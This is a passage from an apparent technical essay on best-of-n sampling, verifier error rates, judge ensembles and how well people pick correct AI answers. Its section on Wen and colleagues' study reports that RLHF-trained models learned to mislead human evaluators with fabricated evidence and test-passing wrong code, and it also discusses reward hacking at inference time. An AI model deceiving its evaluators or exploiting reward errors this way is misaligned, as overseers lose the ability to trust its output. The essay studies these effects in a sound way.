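| ArmoRM (7B) | +13.1 ± 1.0 | +12.4 ± 0.9 | +21.7 ± 4.2 | +26.7 ± 4.0 |

The pessimistic rule helped most clearly with the weakest reward model on GSM8K, where it roughly matched no selection while best-of-n made answers worse. With the better reward models, most differences were within the margin of error. Replacing the weakest reward model with the best one helped far more than changing the selection rule. The comparison also favors the pessimistic rule, because the researchers used the best b for it but fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n. Some of the benefit would probably disappear if best-of-n could stop at the n where it performs best.

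Huang and colleagues suspect that right-or-wrong tasks hide the advantage of their rule, since in their theory a well-chosen n is nearly optimal on such tasks. They expect a larger gap when the reasoning is graded too, but leave testing this to future work. The result for OASST also bears on the cause of overoptimization. OASST is an OpenAssistant reward model the same size as the smaller one that Kwa and colleagues examined, whose scores had light tails. A decline despite light tails would fit Kwa and colleagues' view that error depends on quality, although they tested their model only on random strings.

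Other work adjusts the amount of randomness instead. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies best-of-n and a softer version that sometimes picks lower-scoring answers, and introduces a third method, Best-of-Poisson. Its algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the setting of each method that maximizes the true reward. The paper claims that the true reward inevitably rises and then falls for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-n. That can't be true of every reward model, because in the normal model the gain never falls. The claim is better read as applying to reward models whose errors are of the harmful kind, so it makes sense to check the true reward curve before adopting a remedy.

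*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) pessimistically lowers the scores of unusual answers, then returns the answer with the highest adjusted score. On GSM8K, its accuracy kept improving as the number of sampled answers grew, while the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell. According to the paper, too much pessimism rejects answers that are better but slightly unusual. Every pessimistic method faces this trade-off, since an excellent answer and an answer that the reward model scores too highly can both look unlike the training data.

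### Ensembles of reward models

Averaging the scores of several reward models cancels some of their errors. In the normal model, suppose each reward model's score has a correlation of 0.5 with quality, which means the noise has three times the variance of the quality. If four such models make independent errors, their average score has a quarter of the noise variance and a correlation of 0.76 with quality. The gain from selecting the best of 100 samples then rises from 1.25 to 1.90 standard deviations.

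However, reward models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. If their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, four reward models raise the gain only to 1.48, and no number of them can raise it above 1.59. The mistakes they share are also the ones that cause a decline. If every member of the ensemble overrates long answers, the average overrates them too, and a large enough batch will contain one. The subtitle of *Helping or Herding?*, a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues that Aouad and colleagues cite, says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". A user with an ensemble therefore still has to find the peak, though it may come later and be higher.

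## Measuring a verifier's errors and trying to reduce them

The formulas for the ceiling depend on p, t and f, which a user rarely knows. Estimating them requires a *labelled pilot*, a set of answers marked correct or wrong by a more reliable method than the verifier, such as a longer test suite or review by a careful expert.

### Running a labelled pilot

1. Choose a random sample of the tasks the system will face, and draw several answers to each, typically 8 to 64.
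2. Label every answer as correct or wrong, and record the verifier's verdict or score.
3. For each task, estimate p as the share of answers that are correct, t as the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and f as the share of wrong answers that it accepts.
4. Put these estimates into the success formula for each design under consideration, such as a sample count, a threshold or a number of checks, and average over the tasks.
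5. Compare the predictions with results on labelled tasks that played no part in the estimates.
6. Repeat the pilot when the generator, the verifier or the kind of task changes.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimate judge models' error rates from the same counts. The people who label the answers should not see the verifier's verdicts. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge model checked whether recommended products were in a catalogue, and the labelling form showed its verdict. The paper acknowledges that this pulls labels towards the verdict, which makes a judge look more accurate than it is.

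With few answers per task, the raw shares in step 3 are unreliable. If none of eight answers is correct, the estimate is p = 0, which predicts failure however many answers are sampled. Iyengar corrects for this by fitting a distribution of solve rates to the whole pilot and pulling each task's estimate towards it. If the fitted distribution is a beta with parameters 0.5 and 1.5, a task with k correct answers out of n gets the estimate (0.5 + k)/(2 + n), which is 5% for none out of eight. On CodeContests, forecasts were off by an average of 5.5 percentage points with raw shares and 2.1 with the correction.

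The true positive rate is hardest to estimate on difficult tasks. If p = 2%, a batch of 32 answers contains less than one correct answer on average, so the pilot provides almost no information about t on that task. The user then has to use an estimate from easier tasks, where t is probably higher.

The pilot tasks also have to resemble the real ones. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) had a verifier rank unfinished solutions and continued only the best ones. With 32 solutions per problem, this search found a correct answer less often than plain repeated sampling, because the verifier discarded partial solutions that would have succeeded. On the hardest level of MATH, the shortfall was 23.9 percentage points when the models' training included problems of that level and 32.8 points when it did not. A pilot on familiar problems would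 have overstated the verifier's performance on unfamiliar ones.

Once a user has t and f, they can estimate p on new tasks without labelling any answers. If the verifier accepts a share s of the answers, solving s = pt + (1 − p)f for p gives

p = (s − f)/(t − f)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this estimator to Rogan and Gladen (1978). A random judge from the MATH-500 set has t = 93.1% and f = 50.7%. If it accepts 70% of a new model's answers, the estimate is p = 45.5%. But if f is really 55.7% for the new model, the correct estimate is 38.2%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the method requires t and f to be the same in the pilot and the new data. They often change with the generator, so *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) calculates them separately for each pair of generator and judge.

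### How many labelled answers a pilot needs

Suppose a verifier rejects all 100 wrong answers in a pilot. If its false positive rate is f, the chance of this is (1 − f)^100, which is 5% when f = 2.95%. So the pilot shows, with 95% confidence, only that f is below about 3%. More generally, if a verifier accepts none of m wrong answers, the 95% upper limit on f is roughly 3/m.

For a model that solves a task in 5% of tries, an f of 3% still lowers the ceiling a lot. The table shows the lowest ceiling consistent with each error-free pilot, assuming that t is known to be 0.9.

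| Wrong answers checked, none accepted | Upper limit on f (95% confidence) | Lowest ceiling still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 33% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 62% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 94% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 99.4% |

To show that the ceiling is at least 90%, the user needs to test the verifier on 568 wrong answers with no false positives, or on about 900 with one. Showing that it is at least 99% takes about 6,300 wrong answers with no false positives.

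Small pilots can also give impossible results. In the study of recommenders, the pilot for a film catalogue contained only three labelled recommendations from outside the catalogue. Correcting for the judge's errors with the formula above produced negative rates in three out of four cases. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had 48 labelled answers for each of two test conditions and treated the error rate as uncertain even when the count of errors was zero. Its interval for the difference between the conditions ran from −15 to +20 percentage points.

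The table assumes that the wrong answers are independent, but answers to the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, measure how much this matters with a formula from survey statistics. If ρ is the correlation between the correctness of two answers to the same randomly chosen task, then n answers per task carry as much information about average accuracy as

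effective number of samples = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This number can never exceed 1/ρ. In the answers that Brown and colleagues released for GSM8K and MATH, ρ is between about 0.4 and 0.6, so 10,000 answers to a problem are worth about two independent ones. More answers pin down how hard that problem is, but they give no information about other problems.

Adding tasks is therefore usually better than adding samples. Suppose ρ = 0.5 and average accuracy is about 30%. With 10,000 answers to each of 100 tasks, the standard error for the wider population of tasks is 3.2 percentage points. With ten answers to each of 1,000 tasks, it is 1.1 points, even though the total number of answers is only 1% as large. The same applies to f. If false positives cluster just as strongly by task, 100 wrong answers on each of ten tasks give only about as much information as 20 independent ones, so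 finding no false positives among the 1,000 is much weaker evidence than it appears from the table.

As Bay and Yearick note, the effective number of samples limits what an evaluator can learn about a benchmark average, but not what a user gains by trying one task many times. They also tested whether repeated answers to the same problem are independent, as the success formula assumes. In five sessions of 256 answers each on MATH-500, the correlation left after accounting for the problem's difficulty was only 0.0007. Their analysis assumes accurate labels, so mistakes in marking the answers are an additional source of error.

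### Certifying a best-of-n curve

An evaluator can also measure best-of-n accuracy directly at each sample count, without estimating t and f. But if they then pick the count with the highest measured accuracy, that measurement will be partly due to luck. To account for this, they need a confidence band that covers the whole accuracy curve at once.

*Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) calculates how many answers are needed to estimate the best-of-n curve, with n up to 64, for 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Sampling 64 answers per question, 6,400 in total, gives an unbiased estimate of every point on the curve. A standard design needs 192,000 answers to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that all 64 points are within about three percentage points of the truth. Resampling the stored answers (the bootstrap) requires fewer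 answers but is less reliable. On 185 other sets of scored answers, bootstrap bands with a nominal error rate of 5% missed the true curve in 58 of 925 runs, or 6.3%.

Their own method, the paired audit, certified the MMLU-Pro curve with 79,133 answers. It samples every question equally often and draws two fresh batches of answers each time. How often the two winners differ in correctness shows how much the results vary within each question. At 64 samples, about three quarters of the variance in the winner's correctness comes from differences between questions. That part doesn't increase the number of answers the audit needs, because the list of questions is fixed.

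The resulting guarantee covers only those 100 questions. To extend it to other questions of the same kind, the evaluator has to include the variance between questions again. At an accuracy of 50%, that variance alone gives a standard error of about 4.3 percentage points, however many answers the evaluator draws.

Even on a fixed list, an audit needs a minimum number of answers. Suppose one answer in 683 is wrong but scores higher than everything else. It appears in about 9% of batches of 64, so it can lower accuracy at n = 64 by up to nine percentage points. Sarkar and Baichoo prove that, to allow for such cases, any audit with the guarantee above must generate at least about 1,200 answers on average, and that this minimum grows in proportion to the largest sample count. Certifying accuracy at 6,400 samples would need at least 120,000 answers.

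Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring answer so far, so only answers that beat every earlier score need a label. The kth answer does so with probability 1/k, so a batch of 64 needs about 4.7 labels on average.

### Choosing a design with SPLIT

Choosing between designs takes far less data than certifying a curve, because it only requires knowing which design does better. Iyengar's SPLIT method (October 2026) follows the pilot procedure above, then picks the design with the highest predicted success within a budget. The tests used answers that other researchers had released, covering seven benchmarks, 26 models and six kinds of verifier. The main new computation was running 80,403 programs for CodeContests.

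In most of the tests, SPLIT used 32 answers to each task in a random half of the benchmark to choose a design for each budget. Iyengar then scored each chosen design on the other half. *Regret* is how far the chosen design's score fell below that of the best design on that other half. The table gives average regret in percentage points.

| Rule | MATH, simulated verifier | CodeContests, public tests | MATH-500, judge models | GPQA, judge models |
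|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Always use the strongest generator | 12.35 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Use the most accurate generator per unit of cost | 19.81 | 3.74 | – | – |
| One judge call per answer | – | – | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Nine judge calls per answer | – | – | 1.69 | 3.84 |

The 12-point loss on MATH reflects the design of the test more than the quality of the rule. Small budgets did not cover even one answer from the strongest model, so the rule returned nothing, while SPLIT drew three answers from a smaller model and solved 36% of the tasks. The CodeContests result with real tests is more informative, and there SPLIT's advantage over the strongest model was not statistically significant. A rule adapted from earlier work by Singhi and colleagues did very slightly better than SPLIT on MATH-500 but 1.2 points worse on GPQA.

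SPLIT was more useful for setting a threshold on SWE-bench Verified, where filtering a single attempt at a fixed threshold of 0.5 cut success from 32.5% to 25.1%. SPLIT used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more, because false positives matter more as the number of attempts grows. Averaged over one to 16 attempts, SPLIT's regret was 0.33 points, compared with 2.62 for the fixed threshold and 3.58 for no verifier. It needed separate error rates for each task, since a version with pooled rates had a regret of 2.36 points.

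Returning the highest-scoring attempt did better still, beating the best of the three thresholds by 4.4 points with 16 attempts. Both methods had the same maximum number of attempts, and a task with no accepted repair counted as a failure, so this result doesn't contradict the theorem that favours rejection sampling when the average number of samples is the same.

A pilot can also show whether a second generator is worth adding. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B tend to fail on the same problems, with a correlation of 0.80 between their solve rates. If their failures were independent, mixing them would add five percentage points. SPLIT predicted a gain of 2.4 points, and the actual gain was 1.6.

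#### Forecast errors

A method can choose well among designs even when its forecasts are poor. On MATH, SPLIT's largest forecast error across the designs averaged 11 percentage points, even though its regret was 0.54. Most of that error affected all designs alike, so SPLIT still ranked them well. The next table compares SPLIT's average forecast error, in percentage points, with that of a power law fitted to the same pilot.

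| Forecast | Largest number of attempts | SPLIT | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with a simulated verifier, MATH and CodeContests | 8,192 | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| Success with public tests, CodeContests | 8,192 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Success with the original tests, HumanEval | about 128 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Success with fixed thresholds, SWE-bench Verified | 16 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Success with best-of-n, SWE-bench Verified | 16 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
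| Coverage, MATH and CodeContests | 8,192 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Coverage, 175 systems on SWE-bench Verified | 167 | 2.2 | 1.9 |

SPLIT does better than a power law when false positives flatten the curve, because the power law keeps predicting growth, but SPLIT's advantage is small with real tests. The power law does better for coverage, which has no false positives to model, although the two methods are statistically tied on the 175 systems. The power law also does better for best-of-n, where the result depends on the few highest scores. When Iyengar assumed a normal distribution for these scores instead of using the measured ones, the estimate at 16 attempts went from 2.4 points too high to 7.4 points too low.

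The comparison slightly favours SPLIT, since Iyengar used the version that seemed best suited to each row. When SPLIT selected the version automatically, its errors rose to 2.4 points on CodeContests and 3.5 for the SWE-bench thresholds, still below the power law's. All the forecasts also depend on a representative pilot. When a small pilot contained only the oldest of the 175 systems, every method greatly underestimated coverage, because later systems were much stronger.

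### When a second check helps

A user who finds that f is too high can add another check. In the earlier example, with p = 0.05, t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the ceiling is 48.6%. Suppose the user adds a second test suite with the same error rates and accepts only programs that pass both. If the suites make independent errors, a correct program passes both with probability 0.81 and a wrong one with probability 0.0025. Each pass multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 18, so odds of 1 to 19 become 324 to 19, and the ceiling rises to about 94%. However, the user needs 23 samples on average to find a program that passes both suites, compared with 11 for a single suite.

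If the second suite contains the same tests as the first, every program that passed once passes again, and the ceiling stays at 48.6%. Most real checks fall in between. In the next table, the second suite accepts 90% of the correct programs that passed the first, and the ceiling depends on how many of the wrong ones it also accepts.

| Share of the first suite's false positives that also pass the second | Ceiling |
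|---|---|
| 5% | 94% |
| 20% | 81% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 90% | 49% |
| 100% | 46% |

In the last row, the second suite lowers the ceiling because it rejects some correct programs and no wrong ones. A second check raises the ceiling only if it accepts a larger share of the correct answers that passed the first check than of the wrong ones. Its overall false positive rate can therefore be misleading, and it is better to measure the rate on wrong answers that passed the first check. These can be hard to collect, because with f = 5%, it takes about 2,000 wrong answers to find 100 that pass.

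Judge models share many of their errors. In the MATH-500 data that Iyengar analysed, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If each judge independently accepted half of the wrong answers, only about 15% would be accepted by that many. Checks of different kinds, such as running a program and reading it, are more likely to miss different faults.

### When majority votes lower precision

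Another option is to ask several judges and accept an answer if most of them do. With three independent checks of the kind above, a majority vote gives a ceiling of 88%, while requiring all three to accept gives 99.7%. A majority vote rejects fewer correct answers than a unanimous one but accepts more wrong ones.

Votes can even lower the ceiling. Write T₁ and F₁ for the true and false positive rates of a single judge call, and T and F for those of a majority vote over several calls. The ceiling depends on the ratio of the two rates, so Iyengar proves that voting lowers it exactly when

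F/F₁ > T/T₁

that is, when voting increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. This can happen because a vote amplifies whatever most judges believe. In one of Iyengar's examples, p is 40%, and a random judge call always accepts nine in ten correct answers and never accepts the tenth. Among wrong answers, 60% are plausible and pass three quarters of the time, and the other 40% pass only 5% of the time. A single call accepts 47% of wrong answers. A vote over very many calls accepts all the plausible ones and none of the others, so f rises to 60%, while t stays at 90%. The ceiling falls from 56% to 50%.

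A rise in f does not always lower the ceiling. If every correct answer instead passes 60% of the time, a large vote raises t from 60% to 100%, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53% despite the same increase in f as before.

The benchmarks show both effects. On MATH-500, going from one judge call to nine raised f from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.05, and t from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.03. Voting lowered the ceiling on 61% of the tasks, but the average ceiling barely moved, and measured success changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points. The extra calls wasted money but did little harm. On GPQA, nine calls cut f by a quarter and raised t by 7%. The average ceiling rose from 57% to 64%, and success improved by 1.2 points with four samples and 4.8 points with 64.

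*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) studied the same problem with a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones under the formula for the effective number of samples. Adding more equally correlated judges could not raise that number above 2.6.

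The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. People disagree on many of the items, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable minority opinions. However, Kohli found a similar effective number, 2.0, when the panel had to choose the better of two answers.

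### Combining weak verifiers with Weaver

A vote counts every judge equally, although some are much better than others. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, collected 33 reward models and judge models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. When each selected answers alone, success rates differed by up to 37.5 percentage points. Weighting the verifiers by their accuracy could improve selection by up to 11.2 points over a plain average, but only when the researchers set the weights using correct labels for every answer. With labels for 1% of the data, accuracy dropped by about 20% on average.

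Their system, Weaver, estimates the weights almost without labels. It converts each verifier's scores into accept or reject votes, discards verifiers that look too unreliable, and estimates p from a few labelled questions, usually five to ten. It then works out each verifier's t and f from how often the verifiers agree. If verifiers i and j make independent errors, the share of answers that both accept is

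p tᵢtⱼ + (1 − p) fᵢfⱼ

and the share that verifier i accepts is ptᵢ + (1 − p)fᵢ. Subtracting the product of the two verifiers' acceptance rates from the share that both accept leaves

p(1 − p)(tᵢ − fᵢ)(tⱼ − fⱼ)

So accurate verifiers agree with one another more often than chance would predict, while a poor verifier's agreement with any other is close to chance. Three verifiers give three such equations, one for each pair, which are enough to find t − f for each verifier if they are better than chance. Weaver fits the equations for all pairs together, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each answer is correct, giving more weight to an acceptance from a verifier with a high t/f.

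The method's weak point is that it assumes the judges' errors are independent. If two judges accept the same wrong answers, they agree more often than independent judges would, and the method overestimates their accuracy.

Weaver still produced large gains in the original study. With Llama 3.3 70B Instruct as the generator, its selected answers were right 87.7% of the time on average across reasoning and mathematics tasks, about the level of OpenAI's o3-mini. It improved on majority voting by 13.5% and on a plain average of the verifiers' scores by 17.1%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues reported that it narrowed the gap between coverage and successful selection by 14.5% on average. Running 33 verifiers on every answer takes a lot of computation, so they also trained a single model with 400 million parameters to predict the combined score. This model kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the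 computation for checking by up to 99.97%.

However, the gains depend on the subject. In Iyengar's later reanalysis, selection by Weaver score was well ahead of selection by judges on MATH-500 but fell behind a single judge call on GPQA. The two studies can't be compared directly, because the original reports results for GPQA Diamond, a subset of the questions, with answers from Llama 3.3, whereas the reanalysis used 646 GPQA questions and answers from Llama 3.1. Iyengar does not explain the weak GPQA result. Shared errors among the verifiers could be the cause, but the reanalysis did not test for them. A user could find out which selector works better by testing both on a small labelled sample before relying on either.

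A newer approach lets the verifier compare candidates. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, trained a small verifier that reads the generator's internal representations of all the answers in a batch and estimates the chance that each one is correct. It can detect, for instance, when several different lines of reasoning lead to the same result. On hard mathematics problems, it improved best-of-64 accuracy by up to 6% over strong alternatives. The generator had only 1.5 billion parameters, and training the verifier required labelled answers, so the gain may differ for larger models or for subjects with fewer labels. With such a verifier, an answer's score depends on the rest of the batch, so t and f can change with n. The pilot therefore has to score whole batches of the size the user plans to draw.

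## Estimating how well a person can pick

A person who picks one answer from a batch is also a verifier, with their own t and f, and the ceiling formula applies to them as it does to a test suite. Their rates depend on what they know, how long they read and which tests they can run, so two people using the same model can have very different ceilings.

### Three choosers with the same model

Suppose three people ask the same model for a program that it gets right in 5% of tries, and each keeps the first program they accept. The first person can't program and judges by how the code and its explanation look. The second runs a reasonable set of tests. The third has a decisive test, such as a long list of inputs with known correct outputs.

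| Chooser | t | f | Ceiling | Success within 10 programs | Average programs per acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by appearance | 0.7 | 0.35 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 2.7 |
| Runs fair tests | 0.9 | 0.05 | 48.6% | 30.2% | 10.8 |
| Has a decisive test | 0.9 | 0.001 | 97.9% | 36.7% | 21.8 |

The model's single-sample accuracy is 5% in every row. The first chooser stops after about three programs, usually with a broken one, and has no reason to think anything went wrong. The third has to look through more programs, and their lead over the second is small until both have seen a few dozen.

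The third chooser does not need to be an expert. Someone who does not know how to factorise a large number can still multiply two proposed factors and check whether the product matches. An estimate of how well a person can pick must therefore account for the tests they can run as well as what they know.

### Discrimination and readiness to accept

A person who accepts most correct answers may be a good judge or may just accept nearly everything. *Signal detection theory* provides a way to measure how well a person tells correct answers from wrong ones separately from how willing they are to accept an answer. The theory assumes that each answer seems right to the person to some degree, and that they accept it if that impression is stronger than some *criterion*. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, call separating ability from willingness the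 theory's major contribution to psychology. One of their examples is jury instructions about reasonable doubt, which change how willing jurors are to convict but not how well they tell guilty defendants from innocent ones.

*Discrimination*, written d′, is the distance between the average impression that correct answers make and the average that wrong ones make, in standard deviations. The criterion c is where the reader draws the line, relative to the midpoint between those averages. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas, which in the notation used here are

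d′ = z(t) − z(f)

c = −½ (z(t) + z(f))

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the reader can't tell correct answers from wrong ones. The value of c is positive when the reader is reluctant to accept answers and negative when the reader accepts them readily.

The three choosers have d′ values of 0.91, 2.93 and 4.37. For comparison, people in *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) who tried to tell AI-written responses from human ones had a d′ of 1.36 in one task and 1.10 in another. They were judging authorship rather than correctness, but a d′ of 1.36 with a neutral criterion means being right about 75% of the time.

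Two readers with the same d′ can have different ceilings. Suppose one accepts 84% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, and the other accepts 50% of correct answers and 16% of wrong ones. Both have a d′ of about 1, and both would score 67% on a test with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. But when p = 0.05, the lenient reader's ceiling is 8.1% and the strict reader's is 14.1%.

The chooser who goes by appearance could also improve by being stricter. If they accepted only 5% of wrong programs, then under the normal model they would still accept 23% of correct ones, and their ceiling would rise from 9.5% to about 20%. They would have to read 17 programs per acceptance. Cutting f to 0.1% would raise the ceiling to 44%, but they would have to read about 600 programs per acceptance. I would not rely much on that last estimate for a real person, since a few broken programs that look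 perfect would make it wrong.

### Estimating d′ from a person's verdicts

The data come from a labelled pilot in which the person judges answers without seeing the labels. If they accept every correct answer, t is 100% and z(t) is infinite, so the formula gives no finite value for d′. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a correction that adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of answers in each group. With this correction, someone who accepts 20 of 20 correct answers and 12 of 40 wrong ones has t = 20.5/21 and f = 12.5/41, which gives a d′ of about 2.5.

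This d′ is independent of the criterion only if the impressions from both kinds of answer are normally distributed with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov think the assumption of equal spread is especially doubtful. Researchers can test it with confidence ratings, but not with yes-or-no verdicts, because each rating level gives another pair of t and f. If z(t) plotted against z(f) has a slope of 1, the spreads are equal.

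The mix of right and wrong answers in the pilot also matters, because people who expect most answers to be right will probably accept more readily than people who have just seen twenty failures. A pilot in which 30% of answers are wrong may therefore give a usable d′ but a misleading f for a task on which 95% are wrong.

### Choosing among several answers at once

A person may instead lay all the candidates side by side and take the one that seems best. No criterion is involved, so success depends on discrimination and on how many wrong answers compete. Green and Dai (1991), in *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals*, work out the chance of picking the one correct item among M:

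chance of picking it = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(M − 1) dx

Here φ(x − d′) is the probability density of the correct answer making an impression of strength x, and Φ(x)^(M − 1) is the chance that every wrong answer makes a weaker one. Their approximation to this integral, accurate to about a quarter of a percentage point, gives these results for the three choosers' values of d′.

| Answers, one of them correct | d′ = 0.91 | d′ = 2.93 | d′ = 4.37 |
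|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74% | 98% | over 99% |
| 4 | 52% | 95% | over 99% |
| 8 | 36% | 91% | over 99% |
| 32 | 15% | 78% | 98% |
| 100 | 7% | 65% | 96% |

Each additional wrong answer adds a chance that a wrong answer will look exceptionally good, but implausible answers add little. If 15 of 20 programs crash immediately, a person who runs them is choosing among only five. A generator that makes subtler mistakes leaves all 20 to choose from, and it probably lowers d′ as well.

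The table assumes each batch contains exactly one correct answer, so it fits cases where success is rare, which is when people most need to choose well. If p stays the same instead, a larger batch also contains more correct answers, and accuracy in this model doesn't fall as the batch grows.

### Measured error rates

#### Models trained to win approval

The best-known measurements come from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that score well on a reward model of human judgement. Wen and colleagues applied it to two small models, each with 7 billion parameters, and compared how well people judged the output before and after training.

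For question answering, 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, read the model's choice between two answers about a long passage, along with its argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. For programming, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The evaluators did not know which version of the model they were judging, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

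Training barely changed how often the models were right, but afterward people accepted far more of the wrong answers. On programs, f rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. On questions, it rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for that task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one trained on general preferences. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates on items that both versions of the model got wrong, so a difference in item difficulty can't explain the change.

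A rise in f could come from poorer discrimination or from greater readiness to accept, and either would lower the ceiling. Even if the programmers accepted every correct program, a user with p = 0.05 would have a ceiling of 15% at an f of 29.6%, and under 10% at an f of 47.9%.

The student evaluators worked at least as hard on programs from the trained model, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. These programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so the students relied on their tests. Wrong programs from the trained model often passed all three to five tests, whereas those from the untrained model typically failed the first. When answering questions, the trained model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

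These are small models from 2024, and the time limits were tight. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for true correctness instead, it misled people much less often, so the effect depends on what the training rewards. These numbers are therefore not reliable error rates for people judging current models.

#### Online raters and factual claims

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind team asked online workers to judge whether 1,918 sentences from real Gemini responses were accurate, using their own web research. The workers were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among them was right 80.6% of the time. If workers erred equally often on accurate and inaccurate sentences, so that t was 75% and f was 25%, a worker choosing among answers with p = 0.05 would have a ceiling of about 14%. This is only an illustration, because accuracy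 alone doesn't determine t and f.

#### Experts and mathematical proofs

Experts do much better. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 AI-written proofs of competition problems, graded by 13 judges who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stage of their country's selection for it. Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed 90.4% of the time. If judges err independently and at the same rate on all proofs, each is wrong on about 5%.

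Most disagreements came from a mistake that one judge overlooked, so the errors were mainly false positives. About 57% of the proofs were wrong. If all the errors were false positives, and each judge independently accepted a wrong proof with probability f, two judges would disagree on a share 0.57 × 2f(1 − f) of all proofs. Setting this equal to 9.6% gives f ≈ 9%. The true rate could be higher, because mistakes that both judges missed don't show up as disagreements.

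An f of 9% is excellent when nearly half the proofs are correct, because about 89% of the accepted ones are then correct. With p = 0.05, at most about 36% of the proofs the same judges accepted would be correct, even if they never rejected a correct one, so expert judgement alone is not a decisive test.

#### Experts checking a judge model

In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in the output of an AI system that rates videos of lessons, then had experts on teaching review it. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs, so as verifiers they had t = 90% and f = 56%.

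This gives a d′ of 1.13, better than the 0.91 of the chooser who goes by appearance. But the experts accepted so readily (c is about −0.7) that with p = 0.05 their ceiling would be 7.8%, lower than that chooser's 9.5%. Such people would gain more from stricter standards than from a little more training in spotting faults.

### Limits particular to people

#### Reading time

A computer can run tests on ten thousand programs overnight, but a person who takes m minutes over each answer can read only T/m of them in T minutes. Wen and colleagues' programmers took about nine minutes per program. At that pace an hour covers six programs and an eight-hour day covers 53. If each of the three choosers needed nine minutes per program, their chances of success would be:

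| Time | Programs | Goes by appearance | Runs fair tests | Has a decisive test | Never errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 6 | 8.9% | 21.5% | 24.1% | 26.5% |
| Eight hours | 53 | 9.5% | 48.4% | 89.8% | 93.4% |

With one hour, even a perfect judge fails most of the time, because most batches of six programs contain none that work. The quality of the chooser's test matters a great deal only when there is time to read dozens of candidates. Time also limits how strict a person can be. The strictest version of the first chooser reads 600 programs for each one accepted, which would take about 90 hours.

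Reading faster raises n but probably lowers d′. One compromise comes from radiology. Stanislaw and Todorov describe how radiologists learned to go through all the images with a lenient criterion and then re-examine the positive ones with a strict one, after researchers found that differing criteria partly explained why radiologists disagreed about the same X-rays.

Suppose a one-minute skim of a batch of programs keeps 90% of the working ones and 30% of the broken ones, and the remaining programs then get a ten-minute check with t = 0.9 and f = 0.05. The average time per program falls from ten minutes to 4.3. If the skim and the check make independent errors, the ceiling also rises, from 48.6% to 74%. If every broken program that would pass the ten-minute check also passes the skim, the skim still saves time, but the ceiling drops slightly, to 46%.

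#### Attention

Stanislaw and Todorov note that factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion moves while their discrimination stays the same. Remedies for failing eyesight or poor concentration would therefore not address the cause. I know of no equally careful measurement for people reading AI answers. But if the second chooser drifted from accepting 5% of broken programs to accepting 15%, with d′ unchanged, the ceiling would fall from 48.6% to about 25%, even though t would rise to 97%.

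*Plausibility as Failure* reports that the heavy burden of checking probably increased its evaluators' mental load and the drift in their judgements. The evaluators were a small group from one institution, so this is suggestive at best.

#### Fluent errors

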